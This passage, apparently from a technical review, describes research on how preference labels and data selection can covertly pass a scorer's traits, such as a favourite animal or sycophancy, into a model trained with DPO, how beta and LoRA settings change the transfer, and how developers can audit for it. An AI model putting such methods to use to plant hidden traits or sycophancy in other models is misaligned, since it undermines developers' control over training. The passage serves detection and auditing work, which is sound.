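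Labels alone can also transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write number sequences. A judge told to love a certain animal then labeled as chosen the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction. The researchers compared the trained model with a control on 50 versions of a question about its favorite animal. When the target was lions, DPO on the judge's labels raised the probability of the target answer on 96% of the versions, compared with 4% when the labels were reversed. The figures were 80% and 2% for cats but 44% and 28% for pandas, so the effect was unreliable.

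When the judge instead chose between two responses, as judges normally do, transmission was weak and sometimes went in the opposite direction. The danger therefore seems greater for scores based on the probabilities of whole responses, such as the implicit reward gap. Apart from the factor $\beta$, this gap has the same form as $w$, with preference training in place of the system prompt. So choosing pairs with large implicit gaps under a helper model may select for everything that training changed in the helper, including any unwanted behaviors. This is an inference from the formulas. The experiments above used deliberately biased scorers, so they don't show how large the effect would be with an ordinary scorer.

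Training settings change how strongly traits transfer. Feng and colleagues found that with logit-linear selection, a larger $\beta$ in DPO increased the transfer of a trait, and a small $\beta$ produced no transfer. Raising $\beta$ to make DPO more stable might therefore pass on more of a scorer's traits. Small LoRA adapters also transferred traits more strongly than full fine-tuning. In the number experiment, a model trained with the smallest adapter named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. A pilot that uses small adapters to save compute may give a different result from the final training run, so the test should use the final settings.

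A developer can look for such traits by comparing the selected-subset and random-subset models on behaviors the scorer might favor. Hu and colleagues measured sycophancy with 500 factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. The score is the model's accuracy when the suggestion is right minus its accuracy when the suggestion is wrong. Feng and colleagues recommend asking the model about a preference directly and checking its answers to unrelated everyday questions, since direct questions can miss most of the transfer.

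Hu and colleagues also developed a way to search the data itself. It finds the system prompt that best fits the selected pairs and has the model put it into words. On the sycophancy data, one recovered prompt included "agree with every single thing I say." On random pairs, the prompts were almost always generic. But the search can miss a trait. In three attempts with the 1-billion-parameter model, two prompts let an auditing model identify the sycophancy at least 90% of the time, and the third never did.
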